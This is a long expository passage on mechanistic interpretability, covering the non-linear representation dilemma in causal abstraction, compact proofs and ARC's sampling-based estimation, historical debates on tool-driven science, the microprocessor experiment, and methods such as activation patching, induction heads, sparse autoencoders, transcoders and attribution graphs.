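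The network's representation of the country may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then convert the result back. Most researchers use only linear maps, such as rotations, which suit features that are directions in activation space. The theory also allows nonlinear maps.

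Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Every input produces a unique activation in every layer.
- Some activation in every layer leads to each possible output.
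- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Since each activation identifies its input, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that makes every swap produce the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, in which the map memorises the cases instead of capturing a general pattern.

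Their experiments also matched algorithms to networks that could not do the task. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. Sutter and colleagues tested it on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, of which only the larger ones learned the task. Flexible non-linear maps matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy even to untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map was nearly perfect throughout training.

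In a small network trained on a different task, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but the difference disappeared with non-linear maps. A researcher who tried only linear maps might have concluded that the network stored the relevant variables only in the earlier layers. For another algorithm for the same task, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every type of map, probably because even the non-linear ones were not powerful enough to find the match.

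### Ways to narrow the options

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again. In the sentence-completion task, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's performance. But Sutter and colleagues cannot formally explain why this makes linear maps the right choice. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

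A researcher can instead require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map did work on new sentences with familiar names, so ordinary test data would not have revealed the problem. Researchers can also use knowledge of the subject matter to rule out maps in advance. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes drawing on linguistic theory for this, with constraints that experiments could contradict.

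Preferring the simplest explanation may not narrow the choice to one, because several explanations may be equally simple, and which one is simplest can depend on the language used to describe them. Méloux and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone does not solve the problem.

Better interventions can rule out some rival explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, activity in both halves of a brain region predicted the movement. Each half might have sustained this activity alone, both might have held copies, or they might have depended on each other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Together, the results suggested that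 each half can maintain the signal and restore it in the other, which neither recording nor a single intervention would have shown.

Another option is to look for a description that varies less. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained SAEs learned different individual features but similar subspaces, or groups of directions.

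Méloux and colleagues also discuss the more pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This fits the practical definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues use. The reply works well for XOR, where every input has been tested. But in a language model, two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may make different predictions about an untested one.

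These results show that researchers cannot identify which algorithm a network uses from measurements alone. They first need assumptions about how networks store information. Those assumptions are a kind of theory, although researchers may need better instruments to test them.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

In two other lines of work, researchers judge an explanation by what a program can calculate with it, so nobody has to decide whether it seems plausible. This work redefines a good tool but does not count against the claim that tools are the bottleneck.

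In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic explanations of models to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. Each model had a single attention head, which gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and then copied whatever it attended to.

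The simplest proof consists of running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the model's structure to show that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. Still shorter proofs approximate parts of the calculation based on how the model works. Wherever the explanation of the model is incomplete, the proof has to use worst-case values.

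| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid those checks | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Approximate one minor part of the model too crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The last two proofs take about the same amount of computation, so the difference between their guarantees comes from how well each one uses the model's structure. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the explanation was closer to what the model did. The guarantee can therefore be used to score the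 explanation. But Gross and colleagues had already worked out the mechanism with standard interpretability methods, and they report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

Small errors are the main obstacle to using this method on larger models. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each error was tiny, but they could not rule out that the errors would add up in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to add up. One solution they suggest is estimating what typically happens instead of proving what must happen.

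### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, is pursuing such estimates. The usual way to estimate a model's average output is to run it on random inputs, but this is very slow for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophic output that occurs only when three independent conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

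ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure always allows an estimate at least as good as sampling. Let M(c, x) be the network's output, where c is a context, such as the type of question, and x is the rest of the input. For each network, there should be an explanation π, not much longer than the list of weights, that lets an estimator G satisfy

average over c of (G(π, c) − average of M(c, x) over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x) over x

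in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from sampling that many inputs. With ε = 0.01, for example, G has to do as well as 10,000 random samples. The estimator has to work for randomly chosen contexts because otherwise π could simply contain the answer.

G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, G has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs it has checked are typical. Suppose G has an explanation that predicts an average output of 0, then checks a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. It should return 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would return 1. Only G has to read the explanations, so human reading speed would no longer matter, and ARC expects them to be as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves.

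*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for networks made only of wide MLP layers with random weights. The method starts with the mean and variance of the inputs and uses the weights to work out the averages and correlations in each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. It is more accurate than sampling for the same computation. If the wider conjecture is true, researchers could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, provided they had a record of the networks' training.

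Networks with random weights have not learned anything, so this result does not yet show that the method can make use of a learned algorithm. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the extension to trained networks to be much harder. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on a 432-weight model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained models.

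## Evidence from other sciences: microscopes, brain recording and a test on a microchip

Wentworth's case for interpretability tools relies on history. Edward Jenner developed one vaccine through a single trial, while Louis Pasteur's work with a microscope led to several. Interpretability researchers still compare their tools to the microscope. The comparison supports that case only if new instruments usually speed up a science, which scientists and historians have debated for decades.

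### The tool-driven view of science

The physicist Freeman Dyson believed that new tools cause most scientific revolutions. In a talk that Rickard quotes on a personal website, Dyson counted seven major concept-driven revolutions in the past five hundred years, six linked to Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, plus quantum mechanics. He counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions and gave the telescope and X-ray diffraction as his main examples. He did not list the others, so readers can't check his count. In his view, a new concept explains old things in new ways, while a new tool reveals new things that need explaining.

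Dyson was arguing against Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* is mostly about ideas. He sided with the historian Peter Galison, whose 1997 book *Image and Logic* traces particle physics through its detectors. In a 2003 review in The New York Review of Books, Dyson describes two kinds of detector. Cloud chambers and bubble chambers make pictures of particle tracks, in which an experienced physicist can see at once that something unexpected has happened. Geiger counters and other electronic detectors record only a yes or no for each particle, up to millions of times per second. Pictures dominated until about 1980, while physicists were still finding new particles. Electronic detectors took over once the list was nearly complete and what remained was to measure interactions precisely. This history supports Wentworth's preference for high-bit experiments, though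 yes/no detectors served physicists very well once they knew what to ask.

In the same review, Dyson describes a case in which he thought ideas mattered more than tools. Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein both worked with the technology for synchronising distant clocks, Poincaré as a mapmaking official and Einstein as a patent examiner. In 1905 they arrived at theories of relativity that predicted the same experimental results, but Poincaré kept the ether, the medium thought to carry light, while Einstein gave it up. Both men knew the tools equally well, so Dyson attributed this difference to Einstein's greater openness to new ideas.

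The biologist Sydney Brenner is often quoted as ranking new techniques ahead of new discoveries and new ideas. In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traced the remark to a talk he gave in Basel on 20 March 1980. In his notes, he ranked the three in that order of importance, but he also wrote that progress depends on their "interplay", a word that *Nature* left out when it reported the talk.

### The microscope and the cell

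*Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* dates the first microscope to 1590 and credits the Dutch spectacle maker Zacharias Janssen. Historians dispute this, because Janssen was probably a small child at the time. In 1665 Robert Hooke published drawings of cork seen under a microscope and called its tiny compartments cells. In 1676 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described what we now recognise as bacteria. Yet Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann did not propose that all plants and animals consist of cells until 1838 and 1839, more than 170 years after Hooke's drawings.

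Poor lenses explain only some of the delay. Early microscopes with several lenses blurred the image and surrounded it with coloured fringes, and Joseph Jackson Lister did not work out a good way to reduce these faults until 1830. But Robert Brown described the cell nucleus in 1831 using a microscope with a single lens, a type that Leeuwenhoek had already brought to a high standard. Hooke had looked at the empty walls of dead plant tissue, which did not suggest that muscle or skin had the same basic unit. Schleiden and Schwann identified the right unit but thought that new cells formed out of fluid, rather like crystals. It took until the 1850s for Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow to persuade biologists that cells come from the division of other cells.

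The dates also weaken Wentworth's example. When Pasteur developed his vaccines, around 1880, people had known how to see bacteria for two centuries. Pasteur and Robert Koch added methods for growing microbes outside the body and infecting animals with them. They could then test whether a microbe caused a disease, which observation alone could not establish. In interpretability, the closest equivalent is an intervention such as replacing "France" with "China" in a model's activations.

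### X-ray crystallography

X-ray crystallography paid off much faster. In 1912 Max von Laue suggested that a crystal would scatter X-rays into a regular pattern, and two colleagues in Munich confirmed it. Their photographic plate showed a pattern of spots that looked nothing like atoms. Within months Lawrence Bragg found a simple way to read such patterns. He treated the crystal as a stack of parallel layers of atoms, a distance d apart. X-rays with wavelength λ that strike the layers at an angle θ reinforce each other only if

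nλ = 2d sin θ

where n is a whole number. The positions of the spots give the angles, and the angles give the distances between layers. In 1913 Bragg and his father used this to work out the structures of table salt and diamond. They could move so quickly because physicists already had a century-old theory of how waves combine.

Large molecules took far longer, because the plate does not record everything needed. Each spot comes from a wave with a strength |F| and a phase φ, which is the position of its peaks. To find the density of electrons at a point x in the crystal, a researcher has to add up all the waves:

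ρ(x) = (1/V) Σ |F(h)| cos(2πh·x − φ(h))

Here h labels the spots and V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit. The brightness of a spot gives |F| but not the phase φ, and using the wrong phases produces an incorrect structure for the molecule. Max Perutz began working on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937. In 1953 he showed that he could recover the phases by attaching heavy atoms to the molecule, and in 1960 he published a rough structure.

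The discovery of DNA's structure also depended on theory. The X-shaped pattern in the photograph that Raymond Gosling took under Rosalind Franklin's supervision in 1952 suggests a helix only to someone who knows how helices scatter X-rays. Francis Crick knew this because he had helped work out the mathematics of that scattering shortly before he and James Watson built their model.

*Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) distinguishes instruments that extend the senses directly, such as light microscopes, from indirect ones, such as X-ray crystallography, which require researchers to infer what they can't see. Most interpretability tools are indirect. X-ray measurements lose the phases of the waves, a problem that recordings of a network's activations don't have. But interpretability researchers have no accepted theory, comparable to Bragg's equation, for inferring a structure from activations.

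Tools may still stay ahead of theory for a long time. Dyson returned to the question in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?*, a 2012 essay for the journal *Science*. In response, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argued in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* that tools lead in sciences whose subjects are too complex for theory. Growing a crystal and measuring it, he noted, was much easier than predicting its structure. He also expected periods of tool-driven and idea-driven progress to alternate. The next advance for proteins came in 2020, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict their shapes from about 170,000 known structures, most of which crystallographers had measured. This large stock of accurate measurements made prediction possible without a new measuring device or theory, but it did not supply a simple account of why proteins fold as they do.

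### What lists of famous discoveries leave out

Alexander Krauss, who studies scientific methods, has tried to replace such anecdotes with counts. *Discovery tools* covers all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022. Of these, 149 (28%) were themselves methods or instruments. The ten most productive tools, including X-ray diffraction and the electron microscope, each contributed to at least four later prizewinning discoveries. Their inventors usually set out to overcome a limitation of an existing tool, and most of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money. If the lack of such a cheap tool was holding a science back, the obstacle was coming up with the idea rather than paying for it.

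Other counts by Krauss are too weak for the claims based on them. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) found that all 761 major discoveries in a larger sample required sophisticated methods or instruments. But its definition includes mathematics and statistics, so Roger Penrose's mathematical work on black holes counts as using a tool. A category this broad cannot separate the role of tools from that of ideas. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces more than 350 fields to a new method or tool. About a quarter of them, such as X-ray crystallography, are named after the tool or method, so for those fields the link is true by definition.

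All these samples include only successes, so they show how often a discovery involved a new tool. A research funder needs to know how often a new tool leads to a discovery, which may be much less often. If ten discoveries all used new instruments, but laboratories built a thousand new instruments in the same period, perhaps only 1% of the new instruments led to a discovery.

Lists of successes also omit instruments that misled people. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by judging small changes in the brightness of a spark or a faint screen. Dozens of scientists reported seeing the effect, and for a year N-rays looked like a tool-driven revolution. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed while the room was dark, but Blondlot's readings did not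 change.

*The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (2026) avoids the bias towards famous cases by covering more than three million articles. The share of papers that mainly contribute a new method doubled across science as a whole between 1980 and 2019, and rose in every discipline and at every level of citation. This shows that scientists are putting more effort into methods, but not that understanding grew faster as a result.

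### Wiring diagrams and brain recordings

Neuroscience is the closest comparison, because its subject is also a large network that nobody designed by hand. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. By 2013 they could image more than 80% of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a young zebrafish's brain almost once per second. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) predicted that advances in molecular biology would eventually shift the bottleneck from collecting data to interpreting it.

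Brenner and his colleagues traced the connections between all 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, through thousands of electron microscope images, and published the map in 1986. Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used parts of it to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, and so found the circuit that makes the worm back away from a touch. But *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that the map was not enough by itself to explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

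One reason is that the wiring diagram did not show how strong a connection was, or whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron. It also left out the chemical signals that spread between neurons outside these connections. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Their map of these responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than models based on the wiring.

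In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation, with estimates of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they activated the simulation's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in starting to feed. Wiring data can therefore explain more than the worm map suggested, at least for a short path from a sense to a movement. But the simulation treats all neurons as electrically alike and leaves out most of what changes a fly's behaviour from hour to hour, such as hunger.

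An artificial network's weights are like a wiring diagram without these gaps, because they give the sign and exact strength of every connection. Artificial networks are still hard to understand, which suggests that missing data is not the only obstacle in neuroscience. To find out what neuroscientists could do with complete data, two researchers studied a machine that engineers understand fully.

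### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and reconstructed how its 3,510 main transistors (electrical switches) connect. The result was a simulator that reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which amounts to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

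Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no working controls, so the games only started up. The researchers analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience and compared the results with what computer engineering students learn about how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves a number between small stores called registers or sends it to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which in turn consist of transistors.

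| Analysis | Result | Comparison with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors are essential to just one game | They perform general functions, such as part of an addition |
| Relate each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to particular brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
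| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs are almost independent, but the group is not | Very simple interactions produce this brain-like pattern |
| Average the activity in each region | Each region has its own "rhythms", as in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results; in *Pitfall*, the accumulator does not influence the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
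| Reduce all the activity to six underlying signals | Some match the chip's clock and its read/write signal | Correct, but reveals little about how the chip processes information |

Disabling transistors is the test most similar to what interpretability researchers do when they delete a component. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 were essential to two games. The remaining 186 were essential to only one, because they carry out basic operations that one game happened to need during start-up and the others did not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that these include "Donkey Kong transistors".

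The design of this test also limits how much anyone could learn from it. Jonas and Kording had over a gigabyte of data per second but checked only whether a picture appeared. Each transistor therefore yields three yes/no answers, one per game, and the three usually agree. Given the published counts, the entropy of the result is at most about 1.7 bits per transistor, or 6,000 bits for the whole chip.

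In the last of their analyses, the researchers chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and then compared them with 25 signals whose function they already knew. Without these known signals, they might not have recognised the clock, but finding it did not lead them to the registers or the adders.

### How far the result applies to neural networks

Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscience's methods of analysis may fall short however much data is available. The result is strong evidence that complete recording is not enough, but weaker evidence that better instruments would not help, because the methods that failed were themselves instruments, in that they turned recordings into readings. Jonas and Kording thought that methods designed to look for hierarchical structure, or to combine data from several chips, might have done better. They also said that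 theory would obviously help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

Defenders of the tools can reply that the experiment was unnecessarily passive. The simulated chip would have accepted any program, so Jonas and Kording could have made it repeat a single addition and watched which transistors took part. They recognised that this would have made the disabling test much more meaningful, but decided against it because neuroscientists cannot make a brain run one computation at a time. Interpretability researchers don't have this restriction, and can write any prompt, copy an activation from one run to another, undo the change and try again with little effort. The experiment is therefore better evidence about methods that suit brains than about the best researchers could do with full control.

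Even with this control, the results can be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song, while permanently destroying the region caused only a temporary loss. The sudden change had probably disturbed other regions that could function without the silenced one. Similarly, when researchers delete an attention head from a language model, later parts of the network sometimes compensate, by an amount that varies from one input to the next. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the head did little.

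A trained network also differs from a chip in ways that could make it harder or easier to interpret. Engineers gave the chip separate modules with clear functions, and even those did not show up in the analyses. There is no reason to expect training to produce such modules, and superposition may mix many features in the same neurons. But features that correspond to directions in activation space suit simple linear methods, whereas Jonas and Kording blamed part of their difficulty on using a linear method for a chip whose parts interact non-linearly.

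Based on this history, it is reasonable to expect a good instrument to reveal things nobody predicted, but it is much harder to predict how soon an explanation will follow. The explanation took a few months for crystals, because a theory of waves already existed, and more than a century and a half for cells. Interpretability researchers can run experiments far faster than Hooke's successors could, but they too began looking before they had a theory of what they would see.

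## Case records: taking a network apart into neurons, features and circuits

Most interpretability tools split a network into parts and show what each part does. Researchers have tried neurons, attention heads, learned features and pieces of the weights as the parts. Each choice led to some discoveries that nobody had predicted. But several of the field's best-known findings began with an idea that researchers then tested with existing tools.

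### Pictures of neurons

Much of the early work was on image classifiers, networks that label photographs. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher starts with an image of random noise, measures the neuron's activation, and changes the pixels slightly to increase it. After many repetitions, the noise turns into a picture of fur, a wheel or a curved line. Chris Olah and colleagues published a refined version of this method in 2017.

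"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) used feature visualization to trace circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Pictures of what neurons in neighbouring layers respond to made it possible to interpret the weights between them. A neuron that responds to cars, for example, has strong positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field of view and from a wheel detector in the lower part. The paper also describes neurons that few people would have thought to look for, which respond when one side of a patch is finely detailed and the other is smooth. These probably help to locate the edges of objects in front of blurred backgrounds.

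Another problem was visible in the pictures. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the layer after the car detector spread the detector's information over several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. The hypothesis that guided the next five years of work therefore came from looking at a new tool's output.

The method works less well for language models, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Researchers instead collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and look for a common theme. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that this can mislead, because for some neurons in BERT, the top passages from different collections of texts suggested different meanings.

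### Probes and activation patching

A probe can find only what its builder decides to look for. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Linear probes did poorly at identifying each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, though more complex probes succeeded. In 2023 Neel Nanda found that linear probes worked well when the only change was to test whether a square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

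Probes also leave open whether the network uses what they find. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. For the question about the Eiffel Tower's currency, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the same question about the Great Wall of China, worded so that both questions have the same number of tokens, and save every activation.
2. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower question and record its score for "yuan" minus its score for "euro".
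3. Run the Eiffel Tower question again, but at one layer and one token position replace the activation with the saved one from the Great Wall question. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered activation.
4. Record the new difference between the scores, and calculate how far it has moved towards the difference in the Great Wall run.
5. Repeat for every other layer and position.

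Suppose the difference is −6 for the Eiffel Tower, +6 for the Great Wall and +3 after the swap. The swap then accounts for

(3 − (−6)) / (6 − (−6)) = 75%

of the change. A model with 32 layers and fifteen tokens needs 480 such runs, which produce a map of where the relevant information is at each stage. The researcher still has to think of a suitable pair of questions, and the map covers only whatever differs between them.

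Jesse Vig and colleagues used this kind of test in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant to study how models recall facts. The variant singled out MLPs in the middle layers, and by editing weights there they made a model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers the test singled out were often not the best ones to edit. So a successful edit, which had looked like confirmation that the fact was stored in those layers, is only weak evidence of where it is stored.

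Patching has also led to unexpected findings. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, including some that lowered the score of the correct name and backup heads that took over when the researchers disabled the main ones.

### Induction heads

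The discovery of induction heads depended more on algebra than on a new tool. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied transformers with only one or two layers and no MLPs, which are simple enough to write out as sums of products of matrices. Olah recalls in the July 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the team had no way to extract features at the time.

The algebra separates where an attention head looks from what it copies. If xᵢ is the residual stream at the current position and xⱼ the one at an earlier position, the match score is

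score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

where W_Q and W_K are the weights that produce queries and keys. In a one-layer model, xⱼ describes only the token at position j. In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can add information about the token before it. A head in the second layer can then look for a position whose previous token matches the current one.

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, gives a simple example: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The first-layer head marks "Sally" as coming after "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head finds the token with that mark, "Sally", and copies it. The mechanism needs two layers, so one-layer models cannot use it.

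In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues looked for these heads in 34 models, including much larger ones. The heads appeared during a short period early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers confirmed the connection in small models without MLPs by disabling heads, but their evidence for large models was mostly that the two changes happened together.

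### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Superposition began as an explanation for confusing neurons. To check whether training would produce it, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model in 2022 that had to squeeze a list of m features through a smaller number of dimensions, k, and then recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, W is a k × m matrix of weights, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With two dimensions and five equally important features, the model keeps only two features if all five are usually active together. If the features are rare, it stores all five in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. These directions interfere with each other, but b and ReLU remove most of the interference when only one feature is active.

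If real language models do something similar, researchers have to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. Neuroscientists had worked on this kind of problem in the 1990s under the name sparse coding, so interpretability researchers could borrow a method. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the strengths f of the dictionary's features and the rebuilt activation x̂ are

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

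x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers fix the length of the columns at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns very long.

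Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, "France" at (1, 0), "money" at (0, 1) and "euro" at (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, there are several ways to describe the activation (3, 4):

| Description | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" at 3 and "money" at 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "euro" at 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "euro" at 4.95 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

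Training pushes the SAE toward the last description, so it understates how active the feature is. More importantly, the SAE would use a "euro" feature even if the network had stored "France" and "money" as separate facts and never combined them. The loss rewards short descriptions of the activations, which match the network's own variables only if those variables are sparse in the same way.

SAEs grew quickly. In October 2023 Anthropic extracted features from a one-layer transformer, and its main analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 features for 512 neurons. By May 2024 the company had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when researchers amplified it, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. A month later OpenAI published an SAE with 16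 million features for GPT-4.

These dictionaries still left a lot out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 were replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text no better than it had after 10% of its training computation. The missing part could contain rare knowledge, small corrections or whole mechanisms, and the SAE doesn't show which. Comparisons with simpler baselines have also lowered expectations for SAEs.

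Another problem is that an SAE produces a separate list of features for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson shortened the output by averaging the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages, which gives one short list per turn. They tried both kinds of SAE on an exchange in which a model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

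A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten from them only 74% of the time, compared with 95% from per-token features. Averaging makes the features less work to read and more relevant, but discards detail.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes them from earlier ones. A transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for an MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active features, so a researcher can follow the weights from one feature to the next. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that the transcoders were at least as sparse, accurate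 and readable as SAEs.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this to produce attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If y is the true output of an MLP in layer ℓ and ŷ the predicted one, training minimises

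loss = Σ over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ over features of tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ combines its output directions, and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. This reduces the incentive to understate a feature's strength.

The next step is to build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's features replace every MLP. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. It predicted the same next token as the original model on about half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases.

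Matching the original model's output half the time is too low for a faithful explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues make a local replacement model for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the MLP's true output. They also copy the attention proportions and rescaling factors from the original run and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

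With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Each earlier feature s contributes its activation times the weight connecting it to the later feature t:

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If the "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes −0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.9. Error terms have no inputs, so the explanation can't trace an important error term any further back.

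Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the connections into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The total influence along paths of every length is then

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Researchers keep the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. They then label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

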